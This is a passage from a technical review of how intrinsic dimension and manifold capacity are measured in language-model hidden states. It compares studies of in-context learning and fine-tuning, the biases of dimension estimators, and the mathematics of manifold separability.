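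The shape of the curve depends on the dataset. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles by topic, the ID rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones for every model, with or without demonstrations or fine-tuning. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, the curves show no consistent hump at K = 0, at K = 1 or after fine-tuning. We therefore can't assume that a peak at layer 16 on MMLU is a fixed feature of how these models process prompts. For most combinations of model and dataset, the curves for K = 2 and above have similar shapes.

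### Does fine-tuning raise or lower the dimension?

Both studies compared in-context learning with fine-tuning and reached opposite results. In Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues found a higher ID peak after fine-tuning than with five demonstrations. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned four models on each of eight datasets and found that prompts with five or more demonstrations gave a higher ID at every layer than fine-tuning did. The ID of their fine-tuned models stayed close to that of the original models at K = 0. They point out the contradiction but do not test an explanation for it.

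| | Doimo and colleagues | Janapati and Ji |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | GRIDE, k = 16 | TwoNN |
| Demonstrations | From the query's subject | Random, from a pool of 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on MMLU | 6 passes over 1,439 examples | 4 passes over 1,000 examples |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Hidden states | After normalisation | Layer activations |
| Main summary of the curve | Peak | Average over layers |
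| ID after fine-tuning, compared with in-context learning | Higher | Lower |

Using a peak in one study and an average in the other can't explain the disagreement. Janapati and Ji found the same order at every layer, so it would also hold at the peak.

Normalisation also seems too small a difference. Rescaling every vector to the same length removes at most one dimension, while the fine-tuned and five-shot peaks in Doimo and colleagues' study differ by 4.5. But the normalisation step in Llama models also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change which points are neighbours, so its effect could be larger than one dimension.

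The estimators measure ID at different distances, which could matter if fine-tuning changes the fine structure of a point cloud more than its coarse structure. In Llama-3-8B, Doimo and colleagues found that the ID first grew with k, stayed roughly stable from k = 8 to k = 16, and then decreased. Neither paper includes the comparison with fine-tuning at several values of k, so we don't know whether the order changes with scale. However, Janapati and Ji's TwoNN estimates correlated with an MLE that used 50 neighbours, which makes a complete reversal somewhat less likely.

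The length of training is a more plausible explanation. Both studies used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, with the same setting for matrix size. But Doimo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on more than twice as many examples, counting repeats, at twice the learning rate. Their model reached 94.8% accuracy on its training questions but 64.8% on the test questions, so it had memorised much of the training set. Janapati and Ji stopped after four passes through the training data because their models tended to overfit after that.

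In a separate experiment, Janapati and Ji trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B for 15 passes and measured the ID after each one. The ID sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. It rose on the validation questions for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the model and dataset that both studies share. Longer training could therefore have raised the ID of Doimo and colleagues' fine-tuned model above the level at which Janapati and Ji stopped.

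The choice of demonstrations may also have affected the few-shot intrinsic dimension. Doimo and colleagues' prompts on the same subject share all their examples at K = 5, so they differ mainly in the query. Janapati and Ji draw demonstrations at random, so their prompts differ in their examples as well. Their layer averages at K = 5 lie mostly between about 20 and 35 across models and datasets, whereas Doimo and colleagues' five-shot curve for Llama-3-8B peaks at 16.5. The estimator alone doesn't readily explain this gap, because Doimo and colleagues got lower values at short distances, and TwoNN uses the shortest distances, so it would be expected to give lower values too.

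The two studies could both be right for the conditions they tested. A heavily trained model may have a higher ID than one given closely related examples, and a lightly trained model may have a lower ID than one given random examples. Testing this would require a single experiment that varies training length and the choice of demonstrations while keeping the estimator fixed.

A higher ID does not mean better performance. In Janapati and Ji's averages over four models, fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on all eight datasets. It reached 76.1% on QNLI, compared with 58.5% for ten demonstrations, and 94.4% on SST-2, compared with 83.2%. During training, some of the largest gains in validation accuracy coincided with drops in ID.

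### How the two ways of learning arrange the hidden states

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods under tighter control. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes, labelled with the made-up words "Baz" and "Rud".

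Researchers gave Llama-3-8B the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. With 200 examples per class, both methods reached similar accuracy on new inputs. They then ran all 10,000 inputs through the model and computed the cosine similarity between their last-token states, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

In the early layers, fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt gave similar results. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's states had collapsed into two groups that pointed in opposite directions, one for each class. With the examples in the prompt, the states stayed varied and reflected the particular input through all the layers. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B, a newer model from a different family. Freezing the output matrix during fine-tuning did not prevent the collapse.

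LoRA reduced the collapse in both models, although in Llama-3-8B the result still resembled ordinary fine-tuning more than in-context learning. Both of the other studies used LoRA, so their results may show only a mild version of the effect, which matters when comparing IDs.

Cosine similarity measures how closely the vectors align, and two tight groups can still contain points that vary in many directions, so the collapse doesn't necessarily support Janapati and Ji's finding of a lower ID after fine-tuning. In Doimo and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B had both strong clusters by answer in its later layers and a high ID at its middle-layer peak.

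Confavreux and colleagues also found that demonstrations affect hidden states in ways unrelated to the right answer. When a query repeated an example from the prompt, its last-token state resembled those of other repeated examples, regardless of class. The states of new queries from the same class resembled one another less.

### Variation from the demonstrations themselves

Adding demonstrations gives the model information about the task, but if each prompt has different ones, it also makes the prompts more different from each other. An increase in ID could come from either change. To see how, suppose that a last-token state is simply the sum of two parts,

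$$h = u(\text{query}) + v(\text{demonstrations})$$

and that u varies in 12 independent directions and v in 6 others. At K = 0 there are no demonstrations, so the ID is 12. With randomly drawn demonstrations, it can rise to 18 even if the model has inferred nothing and merely retains some trace of the examples it received.

The same model can produce a fall in estimated dimension at larger K. Suppose v is the average of K vectors, one per demonstration. Its spread shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so at K = 20 it is about 22% of its value at K = 1. Once the spread in those six directions is small compared with the distances between neighbours, the estimate drops back towards 12. Here too, the model only averages its examples, with no step that identifies what they have in common.

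The averaging account treats hidden states as simple sums, which real ones are not, and it puts the peak too early. In this account, the spread of v is greatest at K = 1. In Janapati and Ji's experiment, about five prompts share each demonstration at K = 1, which could keep TwoNN from detecting some of the variation and delay the peak to K = 2. Their ID peaked later, typically at K = 5 to 10, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. But averaging can produce a rise followed by a plateau or a fall, so that pattern is not specific to task inference.

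The check without reused demonstrations tests whether sharing them makes prompts look too similar. Giving every prompt its own demonstrations keeps or even increases the variation between prompts, so the check does not rule out that variation as an explanation.

The examples may have had a different effect in Doimo and colleagues' study. Each question follows examples from its own subject, so prompts on the same subject share much of their text. The last token can attend to all of that text, and this alone could make its hidden states cluster by subject. The clusters appear as early as layers 3 and 4, which fits this explanation, although Doimo and colleagues interpret them as a sign that relevant context helps the model identify the subject.

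The number of clusters at K = 1 somewhat supports their reading. With five possible demonstrations for each of 57 subjects, the prompts would contain up to 285 different demonstrations. If the model grouped prompts only by identical text, one might expect several clusters per subject, but the researchers found roughly one. However, each demonstration would appear in only about 32 prompts on average, and a method that estimates density from the 16th neighbour could easily miss such small groups. Pairing each question with demonstrations from a different subject would have been a more direct test, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include it.

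The most useful control for the ID curves would be to place the same demonstrations before every query, which neither ID study did. Only the queries would then vary, so a change in ID between K = 0 and K = 5 would reflect how the demonstrations altered the processing of the queries. Repeating this with several sets of demonstrations would show whether the result depends on the particular examples.

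Another control would keep the random demonstrations but shuffle their labels. The prompts would vary about as much as before, but the examples would no longer show a consistent mapping from inputs to labels. If the ID curve stayed the same, it would not be evidence that the model had learned that mapping. The curve might still reflect recognition of a familiar task, which is possible even with random labels, so a further control would replace the demonstrations with unrelated text of the same length.

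Confavreux and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed across queries, but measured cosine similarity instead of ID. Llama-3-8B learned from its prompt to classify number pairs using meaningless labels, yet its last-token states still varied from one input to the next. At least for this simple task, that is evidence against the idea that the states for different inputs must become similar once a model has learned the task.

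## How reliable the dimension estimates are

Doimo and colleagues measured a rise in the peak intrinsic dimension (ID) of Llama-3-8B's representations from 14 to 16.5 when the prompt included five demonstrations. A biased estimator could produce a difference of that size or hide a larger one. Researchers measure such biases by testing estimators on synthetic point clouds of known dimension.

### Errors on synthetic data

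*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested ten estimators on 24 synthetic shapes, with 20 samples of each. TwoNN missed the true dimension by 11.1% on average and the MLE by 18.8%. In individual samples, 44% of TwoNN estimates and 60% of MLE estimates were off by more than 10%.

TwoNN's estimates fell further below the truth as the dimension rose:

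| Shape | True dimension | TwoNN estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 10 | 9.1 | 9% |
| Cube | 17 | 14.2 | 16% |
| Cube | 24 | 18.8 | 22% |
| Cube | 70 | 40.2 | 43% |
| Normal distribution | 20 | 17.0 | 15% |

On the same normal distribution, the MLE gave 15.5. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) also found in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that both estimators underestimate the true dimension by much more as it grows.

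In their original TwoNN paper, Facco and colleagues reported the opposite error. TwoNN overestimated the dimension of cubes and normal distributions, which they blamed on sharp boundaries. Their estimate was accurate for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined, leaving it with no boundary. However, a boundary should lower the estimate. When the ball around a point extends past the edge of the cloud, part of it is empty, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than it would inside the cloud. The newer results fit this reasoning better.

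### Why 5,000 points leave no close neighbours

TwoNN assumes that the density is constant out to the second neighbour, which is plausible only if that neighbour is close. Suppose N points fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A fraction $r^d$ of them lies within distance r of the centre, so the nearest one should be at about the distance where $N r^d = 1$:

$$r \approx N^{-1/d}$$

If 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a two-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about 0.014 of the radius away. In 20 dimensions the distance is 0.65 of the radius, so the neighbourhood is not local in any useful sense. Ten times as many points would reduce it only to 0.58, and reaching 0.1 would take $10^{20}$ points.

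The estimate is less accurate for most points than for the centre, because in 20 dimensions half of the points lie in the outermost 3.4% of the radius. For a typical point there, the nearest neighbour is at a distance of about 0.73, calculated from how much of the ball around the point overlaps the cloud. At that distance the number of neighbours grows roughly as the 16th power of r instead of the 20th, so TwoNN should give an estimate of about 16. This is close to the value one would infer from the table for a 20-dimensional cube.

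This error is separate from random error, which is small. The standard error of TwoNN is roughly

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{N}}$$

or 0.28 for d = 20 and N = 5,000. An estimate of 16 from this cloud would have a 95% confidence interval from about 15.6 to 16.4, which excludes the true value of 20 by a wide margin. Drawing more samples of the same size would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

In theory, larger samples solve the problem. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) cites a 2019 result by Kim and colleagues that, for well-behaved surfaces, the best possible estimator's worst-case probability of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the result leaves the constants unspecified, so we can't use it to judge whether 5,000 prompts are anywhere near enough.

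The ID differences that matter for in-context learning also correspond to small differences in distance. In Hadfield's short form of TwoNN, $d = \log 2/\log \mu$, where μ is the median ratio of neighbour distances, so IDs of 14 and 16.5 correspond to ratios of about 1.051 and 1.043. Doimo and colleagues used the 16th and 32nd neighbours, for which the typical ratios are almost the same. A change of less than 1% in neighbours' relative distances can therefore change the ID as much as five demonstrations did.

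With 9,181 questions, random error alone is very unlikely to explain a rise in estimated dimension from 14 to 16.5. By TwoNN's standard error formula, the gap is about 11 standard errors if the distance ratios are independent. A bias that differs between the two conditions could still explain the rise.

### Noise, curvature and regular spacing

Noise can inflate estimates far more than it did on Denti and colleagues' spiral. Before measuring the ID of network activations, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested its estimators on spheres of known dimension, with the same number of points (500) and coordinates (32) as its real data and added noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated dimensions from 1 to 8 by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a sphere of dimension 1. The paper had set a limit of 50% average error in advance, so it drew no conclusions from any of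 its ID measurements.

A rough calculation makes the estimate of 18.7 less surprising. Five hundred points on a circle of radius 1 are about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would move two copies of the same point about 0.4 apart, which is about 30 times the spacing. The distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours would therefore mostly reflect noise.

Using more distant neighbours can reduce the error caused by noise. Huang and colleagues replaced the part of an estimator that relies on the first neighbour's distance with the ratio of the 10th neighbour's distance to the 5th's. This raised the average error on clean data from 6.8% to 9.4%, but cut it from 27.7% to 17.6% when the noise reached 40% of the typical distance to the 10th neighbour. The result favours Doimo and colleagues' use of the 16th and 32nd neighbours over TwoNN if hidden states contain a lot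 of small, irrelevant variation. Otherwise, using those neighbours could make their estimates slightly worse.

Curvature also raises estimates, according to *Manifold-adaptive dimension estimation revisited* (2020), while small samples lower them. An estimate can therefore be about right only because the two errors cancel. The curvature of a hidden-state cloud is itself hard to estimate. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that describing how a d-dimensional surface bends at one point in p-dimensional space takes d(p − d) numbers. For a 14-dimensional surface in Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions, that is 57,148 numbers, and 5,000 prompts are far too few to determine them.

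Dimension estimates can also fail when points are too regularly spaced. *IdEst* (2026) describes a test on evenly spaced points along a helix, which has a dimension of 1. The TwoNN estimate went to infinity as the number of points increased. Each point away from the ends has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of those distances is 1, which corresponds to a very high dimension in TwoNN. Random samples of natural text are unlikely to be so regular, but a designed dataset could be. For example, the 10,000 number pairs that Confavreux and colleagues used form a complete grid, so a TwoNN estimate on their hidden states would need particular care.

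### Vector lengths, duplicates and precision

One problem specific to language models is caused by unusually short vectors. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) found a group of them in embedding tables, which hold each token's vector before the first layer processes it. Two vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41 apart, but both are only about 1 away from a very short vector near the origin. The two nearest neighbours of a long vector are therefore both short vectors, at almost equal distances, which sharply raises the estimated ID.

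In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) measured the ID of embedding tables across model sizes. Quemy reproduced their values for the Pythia models, in which the ID rose from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Removing the shortest 10% of the vectors lowered the ID to between about 10 and 17 at every size, and scaling all the vectors to the same length had a similar effect. Removing a random 10% raised the estimates slightly. In Pythia-160M, putting back a quarter of the short vectors returned the estimate to its original level.

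Quemy tested embedding tables, and last-token states may not contain such a group. But the case shows that an orderly, exactly reproducible trend across models may still come from the estimator. It also gives another reason why Doimo and colleagues' normalised states and Janapati and Ji's layer activations might have different IDs.

Some coordinates in language models have far larger values than the rest. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel called them "rogue dimensions" in 2021. Such a coordinate does not affect the ID if it has the same value for every prompt, because it cancels when we subtract one vector from another. If it varies between prompts, it can dominate the distances. In the extreme case, the distances depend almost entirely on that coordinate, and the estimate falls towards 1 even though the other coordinates still carry information. *HomID* (2025), a benchmark for ID estimators,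 describes this kind of uneven stretching as an underexplored cause of failure.

Exact duplicates put the nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the ratio is undefined and researchers have to drop the point or the copy. Near-duplicates are harder to spot and lower the estimate. If 5,000 prompts give a maximum-likelihood TwoNN estimate of 16, and 1% of them gain a near-copy that makes their ratio 100, the estimate falls to 9.3. Discarding the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues recommend, would remove almost all of this effect. Prompts built from a template tend to produce near-duplicates, especially if many share the same demonstrations and differ by only a few words.

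Numerical precision can also affect the estimates. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values just above 1 differ by about 0.008. The median ratios for IDs of 14 and 16.5 differ by about the same amount, so storing the distances in this format could make the two IDs hard to distinguish. Computing the distances in 32 bits avoids that, but it can't recover detail already lost to rounding in the hidden states. This loss is greatest when points are much closer to each other than to the origin, as they might be when prompts share the same query and task.

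### Can the dimension rise from one layer to the next?

Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the usual rise in ID across early layers can't be real. They prove that a Lipschitz function, which stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, can't increase the dimension of its input. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, so the true dimension should stay the same or fall from layer to layer. But the estimates rose in the early layers when they ran 10,000 prompts from a text dataset through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

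This argument is weaker for last-token states than for image networks. The theorem relates a layer's output to its complete input, but a last-token state depends on the previous layer's states for every token in the prompt. If all the prompts end with the same token, their last-token states in a Llama model are identical before the first attention block, so the cloud has dimension zero. As attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt, the dimension can rise without contradicting the theorem.

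The theorem also defines dimension at vanishingly small distances. By that definition, a strip one metre long and one millimetre wide is two-dimensional. If the points on it are five centimetres apart, however, an estimator will give a value close to 1. If a layer then stretches the strip to a width of one metre, the estimate will rise to about 2. The strict dimension has stayed the same, but the cloud really has changed shape at the distances between its points. (By the strict definition, any finite set of points has dimension zero, and Schulte and Rügamer point out that this holds for the hidden states of finite prompts at every layer.)

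Their measurements are more useful for interpreting the curves. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If two neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, adding 1 to both lowers the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05 and roughly doubles the estimated ID. Layer width can't explain this, because it stays at 4,096. The average cosine similarity between prompts also barely changed.

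The ID curves closely resembled curves of von Neumann entropy, which, like the participation ratio, measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading a rising ID as a sign that the variance has spread over more of these directions. If so, the peak in the middle of Llama-3-8B is a real feature of the hidden states, but it could arise whenever a model distinguishes its prompts in many ways, even if they contain no demonstrations.

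### What agreement between TwoNN and the MLE shows

Janapati and Ji's TwoNN and MLE estimates had a correlation of 0.7 across all their combinations of learning method, dataset, model and layer. A linear fit from one set of estimates to the other would therefore explain about half the variance.

Correlated estimators can be wrong in the same way. TwoNN and the MLE both assume constant density and underestimate high dimensions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Other methods can give very different values on real data. Huang and colleagues cite MLE estimates of 13 to 14 for images of handwritten digits, while a method based on diffusion models gave 66 to 152.

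A high correlation does not guarantee the right order in a particular comparison either. Consider these invented estimates:

| | TwoNN | MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A, K = 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Dataset A, K = 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Dataset B, K = 0 | 30 | 26 |
| Dataset B, K = 5 | 32 | 24 |

The two estimators' values have a correlation of 0.97 because both are much higher for dataset B. But as demonstrations are added, the TwoNN estimate of ID rises in both datasets while the MLE estimate falls. Janapati and Ji's correlation covers many datasets and layers with very different IDs, so their data could contain a similar disagreement. A better test would be to correlate the two estimators' changes between K = 0 and K = 5, with the dataset, model and layer held fixed.

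Huang and colleagues estimated the ID of six classes of images with TwoNN and with one of their own methods, and the two sets of estimates have a correlation of 0.98. But the methods disagree about whether cats or birds have the higher ID. TwoNN gives 26.1 for cats and 25.6 for birds, while the other method gives 32.2 and 33.2. Neither gap is large enough to trust, which is a problem for any study whose conclusion rests on a gap of similar size.

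### When a shared bias cancels

Researchers can still defend a comparison between conditions without trusting the individual values. If the same estimator is too low by a similar amount at K = 0 and K = 5, the difference between the two estimates is informative. The cubes in the first table support this, since a higher true dimension always gave a higher estimate, although the gaps shrank. The estimates for 17 and 24 dimensions differed by only 4.6. Huang and colleagues also found that TwoNN, the MLE and one of their own estimators gave similar rise-and-fall curves across the layers of four image networks.

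The defence holds only if the conditions differ in dimension and little else that affects the estimate. But demonstrations also change how the points cluster in the first half of Llama-3-8B. Doimo and colleagues found that the number of clusters increased, and that the share of points in the dense cores of clusters, well away from the borders between them, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6.

Going from 40 clusters to 65 would shrink the average cluster from about 230 questions to about 140. If a point's neighbours all come from its own cluster, the 32nd neighbour is relatively farther out in the smaller clusters, so the estimate there should fall further below the true dimension. This would make the increase in dimension from five demonstrations look smaller than it is.

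Other changes could make the dimension look larger. If the demonstrations add small differences between prompts in a great many directions, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount and the distance ratios move closer to 1. Differences of about 44% of the original distance to the nearest neighbour would raise an estimate from 14 to 16.5 without any change in how the model represents the task or the queries. We don't know which of these effects is stronger, so we can't assume that they cancel.

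Comparisons between layers have the same problem, since the number of clusters in Llama-3-8B drops after layer 16, at the same point as the ID. Comparing K = 10 with K = 20 at one layer is probably safer than either kind of comparison, provided the cluster structure has settled by K = 10.

### Checks that a study should report

A scale sweep, which plots the estimate against the neighbour rank k, should cover every condition in the comparison. Doimo and colleagues chose k = 16 because the estimate is flat from k = 8, but in 14 dimensions doubling k increases the distance to the kth neighbour by only about 5%. Doubling that distance would take 16,384 times as many neighbours, which is more than the number of questions in their dataset. A flat stretch in k is therefore weaker evidence in high dimensions than on a noisy plane, where doubling k increases the distance by 41%. If the ID is higher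 at K = 5 than at K = 0 for every k, the choice of k at least did not create the difference.

Subsampling tests whether the estimate depends on the number of prompts. Facco and colleagues subsampled a set of 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2. The estimate was stable at about 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images and higher for the full set, which they attributed to noise. In an in-context learning study, one could compute the ID with 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 prompts. An estimate that is still rising at 5,000 has not converged, or is starting to reflect noise. If the ranking of two conditions by ID changes with sample size, the study should not report a difference between them. Janapati and Ji chose 5,000 prompts to keep the TwoNN estimate stable, but a stable estimate can still be biased.

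A calibration like the one with spheres would show how large the bias is likely to be. The synthetic clouds should have the same number of points and coordinates as the real data, along with similar noise, clusters and vector lengths. Researchers could also, as Quemy advises, repeat each measurement after removing the shortest 10% of the vectors or scaling all the vectors to the same length.

Baselines help show what produces an ID curve. Besides shuffling the demonstration labels, researchers could shuffle each principal component's values across prompts, which keeps the variance along every axis but destroys any curved or clustered structure. If the ID curve looks the same afterwards, the spread of variance is enough to explain it, as Schulte and Rügamer propose. Researchers could also test a network with the same architecture and random weights, because a peak that also appears there can't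 come from anything the model learned in training.

The second estimator should rely on different information from the first. DANCo, which combines neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours, had the lowest average error in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, at 6.3%. But it does poorly when vector lengths vary. On 70-dimensional data with varying lengths, it estimated 22.8 dimensions, while its distance component alone estimated 71.2. On heavy-tailed data with 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues found that DANCo estimated about 13 and TwoNN about 22. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) cautions that common estimators rest on different assumptions and are not directly comparable. The useful test is therefore whether each estimator shows the same change between conditions.

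The participation ratio would be a natural addition because it does not use neighbours. However, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that it is strongly biased when there are few samples. They derived a corrected version whose value did not depend on sample size when they applied it to brain recordings and to activations from a large language model.

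## Manifold capacity and what determines it

Manifold capacity uses labels, unlike intrinsic dimension (ID), so it can show whether a model has moved its representations of joyful sentences away from those of angry ones. It extends an older result about how many individual points a flat boundary can separate.

### Separating points

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a point by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the point to one of two classes by the sign of the total. In geometric terms, it is a hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) with one class on each side. Suppose we scatter P points at random in N dimensions and label each by tossing a coin. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the $2^P$ possible labellings such a hyperplane can produce:

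$$C(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

For four points in a plane, this gives 8 of the 16 labellings. Dividing by $2^P$ gives the chance that P − 1 fair coin tosses produce at most N − 1 heads, which is exactly one half when P = 2N. As N grows, this probability drops more sharply around P = 2N. In 10 dimensions, a random labelling of 15 points is separable 91% of the time, and one of 25 points is separable 15% of the time. In 100 dimensions, a random labelling of 150 points is almost always separable, and one of 250 points is separable less than 0.1% of the time. A linear classifier can therefore separate about two randomly labelled points per dimension.

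Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced each point with a whole category manifold, which must lie entirely on one side of the hyperplane. For P manifolds with random labels in N dimensions, the capacity $\alpha$ is the value of P/N at which separation goes from almost certain to almost impossible. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe it as the critical number of separable category manifolds per neuron. In a language model, each hidden-state coordinate takes the place of a neuron, so a capacity of 0.05 in Llama-3-8B's 4,096 dimensions would correspond to about 205 categories.

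### The average correction

To calculate the capacity, Chung and colleagues look at the classifier from the position of a single manifold. They represent the influence of all the other manifolds by a random vector T, whose components are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. T may leave part of the manifold on the wrong side, so they find the nearest vector V that puts all of it on the right side:

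$$F(T) = \min_V \|V - T\|^2 \quad \text{such that } V \cdot S \geq 0 \text{ for every point } S \text{ of the manifold}$$

The inverse capacity is the average of this squared correction over many draws of T:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \langle F(T) \rangle$$

The classifier's weight vector is a sum of corrections, one per manifold. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the average squared length of these corrections the "expected squared adjustment". It determines capacity because corrections for randomly oriented manifolds are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the squared length of the weight vector. Chung and colleagues set that squared length to N. At capacity, the squared lengths of the P corrections therefore sum to about N, and their average is about N/P.

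For a single point, only $t_0$, the component of T towards that point, matters. Half the time $t_0$ is positive and needs no correction. Otherwise the smallest correction moves it to zero and has squared length $t_0^2$. Since $t_0^2$ averages 1, the average squared length is 1/2 and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's result.

Now let the point stretch into a line that runs without limit in a perpendicular direction. A hyperplane can keep an infinite line on one side only by running parallel to it, so V must have no component along the line. Removing that component costs 1 on average, whatever its sign. The inverse capacity is then 3/2 and the capacity is 2/3. Each further unlimited direction adds another 1, so for D of them

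$$\alpha = \frac{1}{D + \tfrac{1}{2}}$$

A finite manifold that varies in D directions has an inverse capacity between 1/2 and D + 1/2. For a segment that extends a distance R on either side of its centre, with R measured in units of the centre's distance from the origin, the inverse capacity is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan R$. This equals 1 at R = 1, so a classifier could separate about one such segment per dimension of the representation space.

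### Anchor points, radius and dimension

The smallest correction always has the form

$$V = T + \lambda \tilde{S}, \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

where $\tilde{S}$ is a point on the manifold or in the region it encloses. Chung and colleagues call it the anchor point. In the segment example, the smallest correction often brings just one end onto the hyperplane, and that end is the anchor. If T points far enough the wrong way, the best correction lays the hyperplane along the whole segment, and the anchor is somewhere between the ends.

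Anchor points resemble support vectors, the training examples that fix the boundary of a standard linear classifier. Replacing every manifold with its anchor would leave the best boundary unchanged. But the anchor moves when the other manifolds change their orientation, so the theory uses its average behaviour over many draws of T. This gives an effective radius and an effective dimension:

$$R_M^2 = \langle \|\tilde{s}\|^2 \rangle, \qquad D_M = \langle (t \cdot \hat{s})^2 \rangle$$

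Here $\tilde{s}$ is the anchor's offset from the manifold's centre, $\hat{s}$ is that offset scaled to length 1, and t is the part of T that lies in the manifold's directions of variation. The radius is relative to the centre's distance from the origin, so a radius of 0.5 means that a typical anchor is half as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin.

The effective dimension $D_M$ depends on how closely the anchor can line up with a random direction t. A small ball always has a surface point exactly opposite t, so $D_M$ equals the ball's full dimension. Chung and colleagues considered a shape with 200 corners in 100 dimensions, two on each axis. When this shape is small, the anchor is nearly always a corner, so it usually can't line up as closely with t, and $D_M$ is roughly 2 log 100, or about 9. Category manifolds in language models also have corners, because each is a finite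 set of sentences and the region enclosed by a finite set of points always has corners.

If $D_M$ is about 5 or more, the capacity is close to that of a ball with the same effective radius and dimension. When $R_M\sqrt{D_M}$ is well above 1, it simplifies to

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R_M^2}{D_M}$$

For a radius of 2 and a dimension of 50, this gives 0.025. Halving the radius raises it to 0.04, while halving the dimension raises it to 0.05. For wide manifolds, reducing the dimension can therefore increase separability more than reducing the radius by the same proportion.

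Even a manifold with a small radius can lower capacity considerably if it extends in many directions. The fuller version of the formula gives a ball of radius 0.1 a capacity of about 1.4 in 5 dimensions but only about 0.5 in 100 dimensions.

### How this dimension differs from the other two

The line that winds through 50 dimensions (ID 1, participation ratio 50) is one of the "ring manifolds" that Chung and colleagues studied. When the loop is small compared with its distance from the origin, its effective dimension is roughly 2 log 50, or about 8. The effective dimension approaches 50 as the loop grows, because a hyperplane has to run parallel to nearly every direction in which a large loop extends, whereas it only has to avoid the nearest part of a small one.

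The ID and the participation ratio stay the same when a manifold grows uniformly around a fixed centre, but $D_M$ can change a lot. Chung and colleagues give the example of an ellipsoid with 10 long axes of radius r and 190 short ones of radius 0.1r. When r is small, $D_M$ is about 14, the same as the participation ratio. Their formula gives about 19 at r = 1. At r = 10 it gives about 192, because even the short axes are then as long as the centre's distance from the origin.

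Capacity also depends on where the origin is. Shifting all the points by the same vector leaves the ID unchanged but changes which hyperplanes through the origin can separate the categories. Xiong and colleagues subtract the overall mean before computing capacity, and skipping this step can give a different capacity for the same hidden states.

Language model papers do not always report these effective measures. Kirsanov and colleagues compute capacity, but they use each category's participation ratio as its "dimension" and the largest distance between two of its points as its "radius". They chose these because the effective measures can be hard to interpret when manifolds are correlated. The substitutes are easier to picture, but putting them into the formula above does not recover the capacity.

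### When manifolds share directions

The calculation so far assumes that every manifold has its own random orientation. If that assumption fails, the capacity can be quite different even though no manifold has changed shape. For example, to keep each of ten infinite lines on one side of its boundary, a linear classifier needs a weight vector orthogonal to ten directions if the lines all run in different directions, but to only one if they are parallel.

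Chou and colleagues (2024) developed a formulation that handles both cases. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses it in this form:

$$N^* = \left\langle \|\Pi(t)\|^2 \right\rangle, \qquad \alpha = \frac{P}{N^*}$$

To apply it, one multiplies each point by +1 or −1 according to its label, then takes the cone of all sums of positive multiples of these signed points. $\Pi(t)$ is the vector in the cone nearest to a random vector t, which now has as many components as the hidden state. The average squared length of $\Pi(t)$ is $N^*$, roughly the number of random dimensions the classifier needs to separate the categories. Because the cone is built from every point on every manifold, it accounts for directions the manifolds share.

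We can check this on the ten lines, assuming their centres are in perpendicular directions. Each centre contributes 1/2 to $N^*$, so the ten centres contribute 5. If the lines are also perpendicular to one another and to the centres, they add 10, so $N^*$ is 15 and the capacity is 2/3, as before. If the lines are parallel, they add only 1, so $N^*$ is 6 and the capacity is about 1.7.

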